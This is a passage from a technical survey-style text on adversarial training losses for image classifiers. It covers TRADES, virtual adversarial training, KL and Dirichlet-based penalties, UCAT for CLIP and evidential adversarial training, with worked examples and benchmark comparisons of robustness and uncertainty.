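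Nobody can settle this by repeating the experiment, because neither the main text nor the appendix specifies the language model, the datasets or the number of random seeds. The paper describes its question-answering data only as a standard open-domain benchmark. It also reports no error bars, so the 0.029 difference in robust accuracy attributed to the entropy term in the table could lie within the variation between training runs.

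## Penalising a change in the class probabilities

A penalty that keeps uncertainty steady can compare a single measure of uncertainty on x and x′, or it can compare all the class probabilities. The simplest choice is the absolute difference in predictive entropy, |H(p) − H(p′)|, where p and p′ are the model's outputs on the clean and the perturbed input. Suppose the animal classifier gives a clean photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for cat, dog and fox, and gives a perturbed copy 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Both outputs have an entropy of 0.39, so the penalty is zero, even though the model now confidently answers "dog". KL divergence compares the outputs class by class:

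KL(p‖p′) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) ≈ 2.46

An entropy penalty therefore needs a second term that depends on which class receives which probability. Cross-entropy on the clean photograph is not enough, because it is 0.11 regardless of the model's output on the perturbed copy. The flip raises cross-entropy on the perturbed copy from 0.11 to 3.00. A KL penalty would also increase with the flip, but it makes the entropy penalty largely redundant, because outputs with similar probabilities must have similar entropies.

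### How similar probabilities keep entropy steady

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, use an inequality that makes this precise:

|H(p) − H(p′)| ≤ δ ln(C − 1) + h(δ)

C is the number of classes, δ is the total variation between the outputs (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), and h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). With three classes and δ = 0.05, the entropy can change by at most 0.233. An output that moves from complete certainty to probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 reaches this limit.

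By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the penalty, so a divergence of 0.005 guarantees that δ is no more than 0.05. In selective prediction with an entropy threshold, a perturbation that keeps the divergence within 0.005 can therefore change whether the system answers only if the clean input's entropy is within 0.233 of the threshold.

The converse does not hold, since the flipped cat has a δ of 0.85 and no change in entropy. The inequality also gives no guarantee for a new photograph unless the divergence there has a known bound, because training lowers the divergence only on the perturbed inputs that a search finds around training examples.

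### One training step of TRADES

The best-known method with a penalty of this kind is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. For an image x with label y, one step with a KL penalty runs as follows. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ instead of λ.)

```
p  = softmax(f(x))                     # clean forward pass
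x′ = x + 0.001 × Gaussian noise

repeat K times:                        # inner search
    p′ = softmax(f(x′))
    g  = gradient of KL(p‖p′) with respect to x′
    x′ = x′ + step size × sign(g)
    pull every pixel of x′ back to within ε of x

p′ = softmax(f(x′))                    # outer update
loss = −ln p[y] + λ × KL(p‖p′)
change the weights to lower the loss, through both p and p′
```

The noise is necessary because the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, at x′ = x. Its gradient is therefore also zero there, so a search that started exactly at x would never move.

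On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used K = 10 search steps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the outer update takes one more pair each for x and x′, making 12 pairs in total, compared with one in ordinary training. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues would take 11 pairs with the same search, so the search accounts for 10 of the 12 pairs and the penalty adds only one.

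With λ = 6, a TRADES network classified 84.92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 56.61% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% on clean images and 47.04% under the same attack. A smaller λ gives TRADES higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

#### KL or cross-entropy between the outputs

Zhang and colleagues report using the cross-entropy between the two outputs, −Σ p ln p′, as the TRADES penalty in their CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments, although later papers usually describe the penalty as a KL divergence. The cross-entropy equals KL(p‖p′) + H(p), and H(p) does not depend on x′, so the extra term does not affect the search. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that both versions produce the same sequence of perturbed images when the attack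 settings match.

The choice between a KL and a cross-entropy penalty affects the outer update. If both outputs are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the KL penalty is zero and leaves the model's confidence unchanged. The cross-entropy penalty is 0.80 and falls only if the model becomes more confident, so it pushes the model towards overconfidence if 0.70 was the right confidence. With λ = 6, it adds 4.8 to the loss for a photograph on which the perturbation had no effect.

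### The bound behind TRADES

The theory starts with two classes and a score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other. An attacker succeeds if the model already misclassifies x, or if it classifies x correctly but gives the other label to some x′ within the budget ε. The robust error is therefore the clean error plus what Zhang and colleagues call the boundary error, the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of an input it labels differently.

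When the predicted label changes, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative. Zhang and colleagues replace the count of such changes with a smooth function of the product, for example log₂(1 + e^(−f(x)f(x′))). This function equals 3.07 for scores of 2 and −1, and 0.18 for scores of 2 and 1. Because it is at least 1 whenever the label changes, its worst-case average is at least as large as the boundary error. An older result uses the ordinary training loss to bound how far the clean error exceeds the lowest achievable error. Adding the two bounds gives a bound on robust error that training can lower, and only the part for clean error uses the true label. The bound is nearly exact for some distributions of data.

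Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. They divide a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no clean errors, but every point is close enough to a boundary for an attacker to change its label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean and robust error of 50%. The training objective favours the perfect classifier when the penalty weight is small and the constant classifier when it is large.

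The bound does not hold for the KL version of the penalty. Two-class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 can swap, which changes the label, with a divergence of only 0.0008 nats. The cross-entropy between the same outputs is just above 1 bit, and for two classes it is at least 1 bit after any flip. The entropy term that rewards confidence therefore also makes the penalty count every flip. For networks with more than two classes and an approximate search, the theorem motivates the loss but does not guarantee anything about the trained model. It also concerns only wrong labels and does not limit the gap between confidence and accuracy.

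### Virtual adversarial training

Four years before TRADES, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, penalised the divergence between outputs in order to learn from unlabelled data. Their method treats the model's current output as a stand-in for the missing label, hence "virtual". In the version that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) describe in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, a step runs as follows:

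1. Compute p on x and treat it as a constant.
2. Move x a very small distance in a random direction, and compute the gradient of the divergence from p at that point.
3. Rescale this gradient to the Euclidean length ε and add it to x to get x′.
4. Lower the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus α times the divergence on all images, labelled and unlabelled.

A single gradient can be enough because the divergence and its slope are both zero at x, so only its curvature matters for small changes. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains that the most damaging direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. Repeating step 2 from each new direction converges towards this eigenvector. Miyato and colleagues estimate that the method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. They kept α at 1 in all their experiments and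 tuned only ε.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the TRADES penalty doesn't use labels either, so it too can learn from unlabelled images. But TRADES searches for the worst case in many steps and lets the penalty change the clean output, whereas virtual adversarial training uses curvature to approximate the worst case and holds the clean output constant. The approximation was good enough to improve accuracy with few labels, which was its purpose. It is less promising as a defence, because one-step searches failed in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Miyato and colleagues got their best semi-supervised results by also minimising entropy, which makes the model more confident on unlabelled images, whether or not it is right about them.

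### Choices that change what the penalty does

#### Cross-entropy on the clean or the perturbed input

TRADES computes the task loss on x and uses the penalty to make the prediction on x′ match the one on x, while standard adversarial training computes the task loss on x′. If 0.70 is a sensible confidence in "cat" for a blurry, unperturbed photo of a cat, the KL penalty falls to zero once the model gives the perturbed copy the same class probabilities, including 0.70 for "cat". Cross-entropy on x′ keeps falling until that confidence reaches 1.

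Cross-entropy on x′ works better when the model's clean prediction is wrong, because it trains the model towards the correct label, while a consistency penalty only encourages the same wrong prediction on x′. A loss can include both kinds of term. For example, adversarial logit pairing combines cross-entropy on x′ with a penalty on the distance between the clean and adversarial logits.

#### The direction of the divergence

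KL(p‖p′) weights each class by its probability on the clean input, and KL(p′‖p) by its probability on the perturbed input. The two are equal for the flipped cat but differ when confidence rises or falls. The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats both outputs alike by averaging the KL divergence from each of them to their midpoint.

| Clean output → perturbed output | Change in entropy | KL(p‖p′) | KL(p′‖p) | Jensen-Shannon |
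|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "cat" → confident "dog" | 0 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| Confident "cat" → three equal classes | +0.70 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Three equal classes → confident "cat" | −0.70 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

"Confident" in the table means a probability of 0.90. At 0.98, the values 0.70 and 0.93 become 0.99 and 1.98. As confidence approaches 1, the larger value grows without limit, while the smaller never exceeds ln 3. KL(p‖p′) therefore seems the better default if the goal is trustworthy confidence, because it penalises a perturbation that makes an unsure model confident more than one that makes a confident model unsure.

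Papers differ on the direction of the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues say that the two outputs in their penalty can be swapped, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the TRADES term as KL(p′‖p). It is worth checking which direction each paper used before comparing published weights.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, so a few confident flips cannot dominate a training batch. It therefore also penalises the worst confident errors less than KL does. The augmentation method AugMix uses it. Another compromise is to add the two KL directions with unequal weights, as *RegMix* (2025) does within adversarial training.

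#### Stopping the gradient on one side

An update can lower the divergence by moving p′ towards p, by moving p towards p′, or both. For the flipped cat, the gradient of KL(p‖p′) with respect to each logit shows how strongly the penalty pulls:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed logits | −0.85 | +0.85 | 0 |
| Clean logits | +0.39 | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Clean logits, from the cross-entropy on x | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

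Training moves each logit against its gradient. On the perturbed photograph, the penalty raises the "cat" logit and lowers the "dog" logit, as it should. On the clean photograph, it lowers the "cat" logit, and its gradient there is about four times as large as the opposing gradient of the task loss at λ = 1, and 23 times as large at λ = 6. This is an extreme case, but it helps explain why TRADES loses accuracy on clean images.

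A stop-gradient treats one output as a constant during the update. Virtual adversarial training applies it to the clean output, which removes the second row of the table. Applying it to the perturbed output keeps only the second row, which is the problem with the consistency loss of Hiremath and Hiremath. TRADES applies it to neither output. The pull on the clean output may help calibration somewhat, because it lowers confidence on images whose predicted class is easy to change. Qin and colleagues found that ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were most overconfident on those images.

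The target can also come from a second network. For extra unlabelled images, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* compares the output on x′ with that of a fixed network trained in the ordinary way. *D2R* (2025) uses a guide model for the clean outputs and combines KL divergence with a mean squared error. Using a separate network prevents the target from shifting with the perturbed outputs, but the target then includes that network's errors and overconfidence.

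### What the search should maximise

Searching for the highest cross-entropy on the correct label and searching for the highest KL divergence give almost identical results when the model is confident and right about x, but they differ when the model is wrong. If the model labels a clean image of a cat "dog", the KL search looks for any output unlike "dog", so it may return a perturbed copy that the model correctly labels "cat". The penalty then pulls the correct prediction on that copy towards "dog".

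Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, instead search for the x′ with the highest predictive entropy, as Do and colleagues did. With two classes, entropy rises as x′ approaches the decision boundary, peaks there, and falls on the other side. The search therefore tends to stop near the boundary, while a search driven by the loss continues into the wrong class's region. Their inner loop is PGD with entropy in place of the loss and a random number of steps, so the perturbed images end up at different distances from x. Only the outer update needs labels, because it lowers the ordinary cross-entropy on x′, or on both x and x′.

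Stopping at the boundary makes large budgets safer. Suppose two classes have their centres at −1 and +1 on a line and the budget is 1.5. A loss-driven search moves a point from −1 to +0.5, much nearer the other class, but training still uses the original label. Pagliardini and colleagues show that training on such points can reduce accuracy to zero here once the budget exceeds half the distance between the centres. With the entropy search, the boundary moves on average towards the midpoint, whatever the budget. The proof assumes a simplified update rule and one-dimensional data, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not cover neural networks.

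Their experiments used AutoAttack. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation. Each method's results are for the training budget that gave it the best average robust accuracy at 0.01 and 0.03.

| Search and task loss | Training budget | Clean | 0.01 per pixel | 0.03 per pixel | Euclidean size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-driven, cross-entropy on x′ | 0.03 | 83.8 | 72.9 | 47.6 | 25.5 |
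| Entropy-driven, cross-entropy on x and x′ | 0.05 | 83.4 | 74.1 | 45.3 | 25.5 |
| Entropy-driven, cross-entropy on x′ | 0.08 | 87.5 | 76.9 | 37.1 | 21.4 |

The entropy search did better on clean images and small perturbations when the task loss used x′ alone, but that version lost more than ten points at 0.03. Without data augmentation, it was slightly ahead at 0.03 as well (33.4% against 31.2%). On SVHN, both entropy-driven versions again did better at 0.01 and worse at 0.03. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, loss-driven training kept 58.3% accuracy at the largest per-pixel budget, and the entropy-driven versions kept at most 49.6%. Under a Euclidean limit of 1.5, the result reversed, and the better entropy-driven version reached 34.1%, compared with 2.8% for loss-driven training and 5.6% for TRADES.

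Pagliardini and colleagues did not measure calibration or selective prediction. An entropy search would probably do little against confident errors, because it finds near-ties instead. The KL penalty for moving from a confident "cat" to a near-tie with probabilities of 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05 is 0.46, compared with 2.46 for moving to a confident "dog". Combining an entropy search with an entropy penalty would make this weakness worse, since neither would detect a flip from one confident prediction to another.

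Sournac and colleagues compared three search objectives in a model that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, keeping the rest of the training fixed. Accuracy, averaged over clean images and AutoAttack, was between 71.3% and 71.5% for all three. AUGRC, for which lower is better, was 0.0638 when the search maximised cross-entropy, 0.0678 when it maximised KL divergence, and 0.0667 when it maximised an improved version of KL. Maximising cross-entropy, which uses the label, gave the most useful uncertainty here, so the search need not maximise the quantity that the penalty measures.

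### Refinements of the KL term

The improved version comes from a line of work that splits KL divergence into two parts. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that KL(p‖p′) has the same gradients as

¼ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼpₖ (clean gapⱼₖ − perturbed gapⱼₖ)² − Σⱼ pⱼ ln p′ⱼ

where a gap is the difference between the logits of classes j and k. In the squared part, the update treats the weights pⱼpₖ and the perturbed gaps as constants, so this part moves only the clean logits. In the cross-entropy part, it treats p as a constant and moves only the perturbed logits. The two parts correspond to the two rows of KL pulls in the gradient table above, and a stop-gradient on the clean output removes the squared part entirely.

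Cui and colleagues make three changes to the squared part:

- They let it move the perturbed logits as well as the clean ones.
- They raise the weights pⱼpₖ to a power of 0.4. For the confident cat, the weight on the gap between cat and dog is 18 times the weight on the gap between dog and fox, and the power reduces this ratio to about 3.
- They compute the weights from the average output for the image's true class. If the model mistakes one cat for a dog, its own output would put most of the weight on gaps that involve "dog", while the class average keeps it on gaps that involve "cat".

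They added the changes one at a time to an improved version of TRADES on CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| Same loss, written in two parts | 62.54 | 30.20 |
| Squared part also moves perturbed logits | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| With flatter weights | 64.15 | 31.70 |
| With weights from class averages | 65.76 | 31.91 |

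The first two rows should be equal in theory, but they differ by 0.09 points under attack. Letting the squared part move the perturbed logits gains 0.22 points, which is not much larger than that difference. Flatter weights account for most of the extra robustness, and class averages mainly improve clean accuracy. The final loss also gives the squared part four times as much weight, relative to the cross-entropy part, as KL does, so the improvement may come partly from the balance between the parts.

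Extra data matters far more than the exact form of the loss. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary augmentation, a model trained with the new loss reached 57.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.17% for an earlier TRADES variant. With 20 million generated training images, the new loss gave 67.75%, and the same recipe with ordinary KL gave 67.31%. Cui and colleagues did not test whether these models' confidence was reliable.

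Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, question how closely the model's response to x′ should match its response to x. On CIFAR-10, they weakened the perturbations only for training images whose predicted label an attacker could change with less than a tenth of the perturbation budget. This barely changed robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. They argue that the predicted label should stay fixed while the model's internal representation is free to change with the input. To compute their penalty, they perturb two augmented versions of an image and blend the results. The model's output on this blend should match the same blend of its outputs on the two unperturbed versions. The penalty therefore encourages the output to vary smoothly between versions of an image, whereas TRADES encourages a constant output around each one.

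#### Effect on the ranking of answers

Sournac and colleagues retrained several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and training budget, and used predictive entropy to decide which answers to reject. Two of the methods add adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs both the network's weights and its inputs during training. The results are averages of three runs with basic augmentation.

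| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Clean AUGRC | AutoAttack AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 51.63 | 0.0279 | 0.1232 |
| TRADES | 84.53 | 52.92 | 0.0383 | 0.1282 |
| Adversarial training with weight perturbation | 85.28 | 53.57 | 0.0296 | 0.1164 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.89 | 55.85 | 0.0358 | 0.1126 |
| Improved KL | 85.04 | 56.18 | 0.0348 | 0.1127 |

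TRADES was more accurate under attack than adversarial training, but its AUGRC was worse on both clean and attacked images. The two methods' accuracies on clean images were within 0.6 points of each other, so lower accuracy cannot explain the worse AUGRC there. Calculated from the AUGRC formula, the chance that a right answer has lower entropy than a wrong one was about 0.87 for adversarial training and 0.80 for TRADES. With weight perturbation, the difference narrows to 0.85 against 0.81. Under attack, TRADES with weight perturbation has a better AUGRC than adversarial training with weight perturbation, but only because it makes fewer errors. By the same formula, its entropy is still worse at ranking right answers ahead of wrong ones.

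The improved KL loss did slightly worse than TRADES plus weight perturbation over four kinds of augmentation, with an average accuracy of 69.90% against 70.29% and an AUGRC of 0.0800 against 0.0768. Adversarial training without any penalty had the lowest average accuracy of the three, 68.05%, but a better AUGRC than the improved KL loss, 0.0785.

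## Penalising a change in the amount of evidence

TRADES and similar methods compare class probabilities, which don't show how much support the model has for them. A classifier can express this support by outputting a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter per class. Dividing each parameter by the total of all the parameters gives the average class probabilities. The total, called the evidence, determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average.

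Suppose an attack changes the animal classifier's parameters for a photograph of a cat from (40, 4, 4) to (10, 1, 1).

| | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Evidence | 48 | 12 |
| Uncertainty score, C/(evidence + C) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the probability of "cat" | 0.05 | 0.10 |

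The uncertainty score, where C is the number of classes, more than triples. The class probabilities are unchanged, so a KL penalty on them is zero. If the logits are the logarithms of the parameters, the attack has lowered every logit by ln 4, or 1.39, and softmax cancels a change shared by all logits. The KL divergence between the two Dirichlet distributions does reflect the loss of evidence. It is 1.96 with the perturbed distribution first and 0.73 with the clean one first.

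Whether the lost evidence matters depends on how the system decides when to answer. A system that thresholds predictive entropy treats the two photographs alike, but one that thresholds the uncertainty score may answer for the first and decline to answer for the second.

### UCAT: evidence from CLIP's similarity scores

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "This is a photo of a dog". It turns the image and each caption into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (ICML 2026) addresses CLIP's false confidence under attack with UCAT (Uncertainty-Calibrated Adversarial fine-Tuning). UCAT retrains CLIP's image encoder and leaves its text encoder fixed.

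UCAT converts the cosine for class k into a Dirichlet parameter:

αₖ = exp((cosineₖ + 1)/τ′), with τ′ = 0.07

A cosine is never below −1, so every parameter is at least 1. Dividing the parameters by their total gives a softmax of the cosines with temperature τ′. The predicted class is therefore the same as CLIP's, but the probabilities are softer because CLIP uses a lower temperature, about 0.01. For cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, CLIP gives the first class a probability of 0.99, and the Dirichlet average gives it 0.58.

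The training loss is

L = cross-entropy on x′ + λ × KL(Dir(α′)‖Dir(α))

where α′ and α are the parameters for the perturbed and the clean image, and a PGD search supplies x′. The clean image affects the loss only through the penalty.

#### How much evidence the formula produces

The same three cosines give parameters of about 116 million, 57 million and 28 million. With that much evidence, the uncertainty score is practically zero for any image, and the penalty behaves differently from the example with 48 and 12. When evidence is large, the KL divergence with the perturbed distribution first is approximately

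evidence on x × KL(p‖p′)

where p and p′ are the average probabilities. Even for a flip from (40, 4, 4) to (4, 40, 4), this gives 83, close to the exact value of 87. At 200 million, a fourfold loss of evidence with no change in the probabilities costs only about 1.6. Moving the probabilities from 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14 to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 costs about 50,000. Taken literally, then, the formula yields a heavily weighted penalty on changes in the softened probabilities, and a change in the amount of evidence hardly counts.

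The paper's weight setting suggests a different scale for the parameters. It uses the constant 2/e^0.07, about 1.9, which the paper describes as the upper limit of the exponent in the mapping. In the published formula, that limit is 2/0.07, about 29. If the code divides by e^0.07, the parameters lie between 1 and 6.5, and the penalty would respond to evidence much as in the small example. But raising τ′ from 0.01 to 0.07 lifted average clean accuracy from 44.98% to 54.17%. Such a large effect fits the published formula better, because e^0.07 is only 6% larger than e^0.01.

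#### The ablation

The paper compares several penalties by training on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and averaging accuracy over 16 datasets. It uses a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual size for small images.

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on x′ only | 43.83 | 29.86 | 28.74 |
| With softmax KL, clean first | 45.03 | 30.12 | 29.13 |
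| With softmax KL, perturbed first | 45.05 | 29.98 | 28.80 |
| With Dirichlet KL, clean first ("forward") | 36.72 | 25.01 | 24.36 |
| With Dirichlet KL, perturbed first ("reverse") | 54.17 | 32.20 | 30.58 |

Adding the reverse Dirichlet penalty to cross-entropy raised clean accuracy by more than ten points and accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly two. The forward version did worse than no penalty. The paper attributes the difference between the two versions to reverse KL preserving the structure of the clean distribution. It attributes the reverse penalty's advantage over softmax KL to preserving the amount of evidence.

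That second explanation is doubtful. The Dirichlet penalty also uses a softer temperature and a much larger scale than softmax KL, and the ablation doesn't include a softmax penalty with the same temperature and a separately tuned weight. Another reason for doubt is that the reverse penalty, the version that worked, penalises false confidence less than the forward penalty does, although false confidence is the problem that motivated the method. If an attack falsely raises the evidence from 12 to 48 in the small example, the reverse penalty is 0.73 and the forward penalty is 1.96.

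Performance also depended on τ′. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 increased accuracy on clean images from 46.65% to 55.18% but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.77% to 27.88%.

#### Transfer to other datasets

In the main comparison, UCAT averaged 30.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. The next-best method, TGA-ZSR, which adds text-guided attention to adversarial training, averaged 30.52%. The table also includes CLIP models trained with TRADES and with DKL, an earlier version of the improved KL loss. The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack on individual datasets.

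| Method | Clean average (%) | AutoAttack average (%) | TinyImageNet | EuroSAT | PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCAT | 54.17 | 30.58 | 45.80 | 2.26 | 29.51 |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.91 | 30.52 | 49.26 | 11.26 | 48.00 |
| TRADES | 38.71 | 28.33 | 52.19 | 11.77 | 46.42 |
| DKL | 39.76 | 28.31 | 54.71 | 11.72 | 43.48 |

Of the four methods, UCAT was the least robust on TinyImageNet, the dataset it was trained on, but the best on average across the other datasets. The methods developed for ordinary adversarial training show the opposite pattern.

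EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten kinds of land, and PCAM contains images of tissue with or without tumour. UCAT does much worse than its rivals on both, which the paper attributes to the images differing so much from CLIP's training data that the clean output has little structure worth preserving. However, the rivals' scores are also close to what a model would get by giving every image the same answer, which would make it hard to attack but useless. On PCAM, UCAT and TGA-ZSR both classify only about half of the clean images correctly, which is the chance rate for two classes. Without these two datasets, UCAT averages 32.7% under AutoAttack and TGA-ZSR 30.7%.

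The methods differed more clearly in a stronger setting, with ten search steps and a budget of 2/255 in both training and testing. UCAT kept 20.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.48% for cross-entropy alone and 12.30% for TGA-ZSR. TGA-ZSR remained more accurate on clean images, at 53.25% against UCAT's 45.21%. Under two other strong attacks, CAA and A³, UCAT kept about 22% accuracy and cross-entropy alone kept about 20.5%. When the training set was the full ImageNet, UCAT led the next-best method by only 1.1 points under one attack and 0.2 under the other.

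UCAT also transferred to MS-COCO, a dataset of photographs that each contain several labelled objects. The test computed F1 for the model's three highest-ranked labels. F1 combines the share of those labels that are right with the share of the true labels they include. Under an attack with a budget of 2/255, UCAT scored 31.8 and the best rival 28.5. On clean photographs it scored 42.1, below the original CLIP (45.9) and one of the rivals (44.4). Its advantage was smaller or absent when the measure covered the ranking of all labels. At a budget of 4/255, for instance, its average precision was 14.6, against 17.6 for cross-entropy alone.

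Some of the baseline figures are inconsistent. The original CLIP scores 0.51% under AutoAttack in the main comparison and 5.58% in the comparison of model designs, although both dataset averages use the same budget. Its accuracy under PGD is 3.46% in one table and 0.05% in another. A larger CLIP model is listed with 0.07% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 59.15% for the smaller one, so the 0.07% is almost certainly an error. UCAT's own averages agree across the tables, and the comparisons with other trained models don't depend on the original CLIP's score. But UCAT's improvement over the original CLIP varies with the table used. These tests also use a version of AutoAttack that runs only two attacks, both based on PGD, instead of the usual four.

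#### Did the uncertainty improve?

The paper reports that UCAT had a lower calibration error than the other trained models under AutoAttack at 2/255, and that its uncertainty was better at identifying errors. The paper used the ordinary class probabilities to measure calibration. For the evidence-based score, the exponentials were too large, so it changed the mapping by applying softplus, a smooth function that is nearly linear for large inputs, and raising CLIP's temperature to 0.07.

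These changes preserve the order of the classes within one image, but replacing the exponential with softplus can reverse the order of two images by uncertainty, although the paper states that this ranking is preserved. An image with cosines of 0.30 and 0.10 has about 123 million units of evidence under the original mapping, and one with two cosines of 0.22 has 74 million. With softplus, the totals are 34.3 and 34.9. The results for evidence-based uncertainty therefore provide little information about the quantity in the training loss.

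### Evidential adversarial training

Evidential adversarial training, or EV-AT, trains a Dirichlet classifier from the start. Sournac and colleagues published it in July 2026, together with the benchmark whose results for TRADES and improved KL showed worse rankings than plain adversarial training. The network outputs a non-negative number eₖ for each class. The Dirichlet parameter is αₖ = eₖ + 1, and its logarithm is ηₖ = ln αₖ. The loss is

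L = evidential loss on x + β × IKL(η, η′)

where IKL is the improved KL divergence and β is the weight. The inner search looks for the x′ with the largest IKL, and the outer update then reduces it.

The evidential loss has two terms. According to the main text, the first is −ln(α_y/S), where y is the correct class and S is the evidence. This is ordinary cross-entropy on the average probabilities. The list of training settings instead gives the expected negative log-likelihood, which averages −ln(probability of y) over the whole Dirichlet distribution. The second term penalises evidence for wrong classes. It sets the correct class's parameter to 1 and measures the KL divergence from the result to a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1. If the photograph shows a cat, this term is 3.93 for parameters of (4, 40, 4) and 2.29 for (1, 10, 1), so the penalty is larger when more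 evidence supports the wrong answer "dog". The term's weight rises to 0.1 during training.

#### The stability lemma

Sournac and colleagues compare logarithms because an equal change in every ηₖ multiplies all the parameters by the same factor. Their lemma assumes that a perturbation changes no ηₖ by more than ρ. Then:

- each parameter changes by a factor between e^(−ρ) and e^ρ;
- the evidence changes by a factor in the same range;
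- each average probability changes by a factor between e^(−2ρ) and e^(2ρ).

The first statement follows from the definition of η. The evidence is the sum of the parameters, so the factor by which it changes is a weighted average of the factors by which they change, and must lie in the same range. A probability is a parameter divided by the evidence, and the exponent doubles because the two move in opposite directions in the worst case. With ρ = 0.1, evidence of 48 stays between 43 and 53, and a probability of 0.83 cannot fall below 0.68. The fall from (40, 4, 4) to (10, 1, 1) has a ρ of 1.39.

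The lemma is correct, but EV-AT's penalty does not keep ρ small. IKL depends only on the gaps between the entries of η and on their softmax. Subtracting 1.39 from every entry changes neither, so IKL does not penalise the fall in evidence from 48 to 12. The fall doesn't change the predictions either, because the softmax of η equals the average probabilities. The penalty therefore controls the same kind of change as in an ordinary softmax classifier.

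Unlike ordinary KL and IKL, a squared distance between η and η′ would penalise a uniform loss of evidence. Sournac and colleagues tested this penalty with AugMix augmentation and averaged the results over clean images and AutoAttack. Accuracy was 69.81% and AUGRC 0.0764, compared with 70.61% and 0.0760 for ordinary KL and 71.51% and 0.0667 for IKL. The squared distance therefore performed worst on both measures, although its AUGRC was only slightly worse than that of ordinary KL.

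#### The benchmark

The benchmark trains seven methods under the same conditions, with four kinds of image augmentation and three random seeds each. The table gives averages over results on clean images and under AutoAttack for a large network on CIFAR-10. "WP" stands for adversarial weight perturbation, and AUROC measures only the ranking.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
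| Adversarial training | 68.05 | 0.0785 | 0.909 |
| Adversarial training + WP | 68.07 | 0.0802 | 0.892 |
| TRADES | 68.53 | 0.0849 | 0.867 |
| TRADES + WP | 70.29 | 0.0768 | 0.864 |
| Improved KL (includes WP) | 69.90 | 0.0800 | 0.852 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 68.56 | 0.0851 | 0.869 |
| EV-AT (includes WP) | 71.84 | 0.0652 | 0.903 |

Robust accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty ranking are only weakly related. Among the six competing methods, the correlation between average accuracy and AUGRC is about −0.4, even though AUGRC improves automatically as errors become rarer. Six methods are too few for a precise estimate, but AUROC also suggests a weak relationship, since plain adversarial training has the lowest accuracy and the best uncertainty ranking.

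EV-AT improves on TRADES with weight perturbation by 1.55 points in accuracy and 0.0116 in AUGRC. It also has a better AUGRC than plain adversarial training. The AUROCs of those two methods are close, so this gain comes from making fewer errors. The AUGRC gain over TRADES comes from both higher accuracy and better ranking.

A Dirichlet output alone does not produce this improvement. TRADES-EMFF, which combines Dirichlet outputs from several sets of image features, has the worst AUGRC in the table.

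EV-AT also did well on corrupted images, which the benchmark creates with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five strengths. Averaged over the four augmentations, its accuracy was about 80%, against 78% for the best competing method. Its AUGRC was 0.0474, compared with 0.0587 for plain adversarial training and 0.0628 for TRADES with weight perturbation. TRADES-EMFF was slightly more accurate than EV-AT under one augmentation, at 81.4% against 81.1%.

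The advantage was smaller in other settings:

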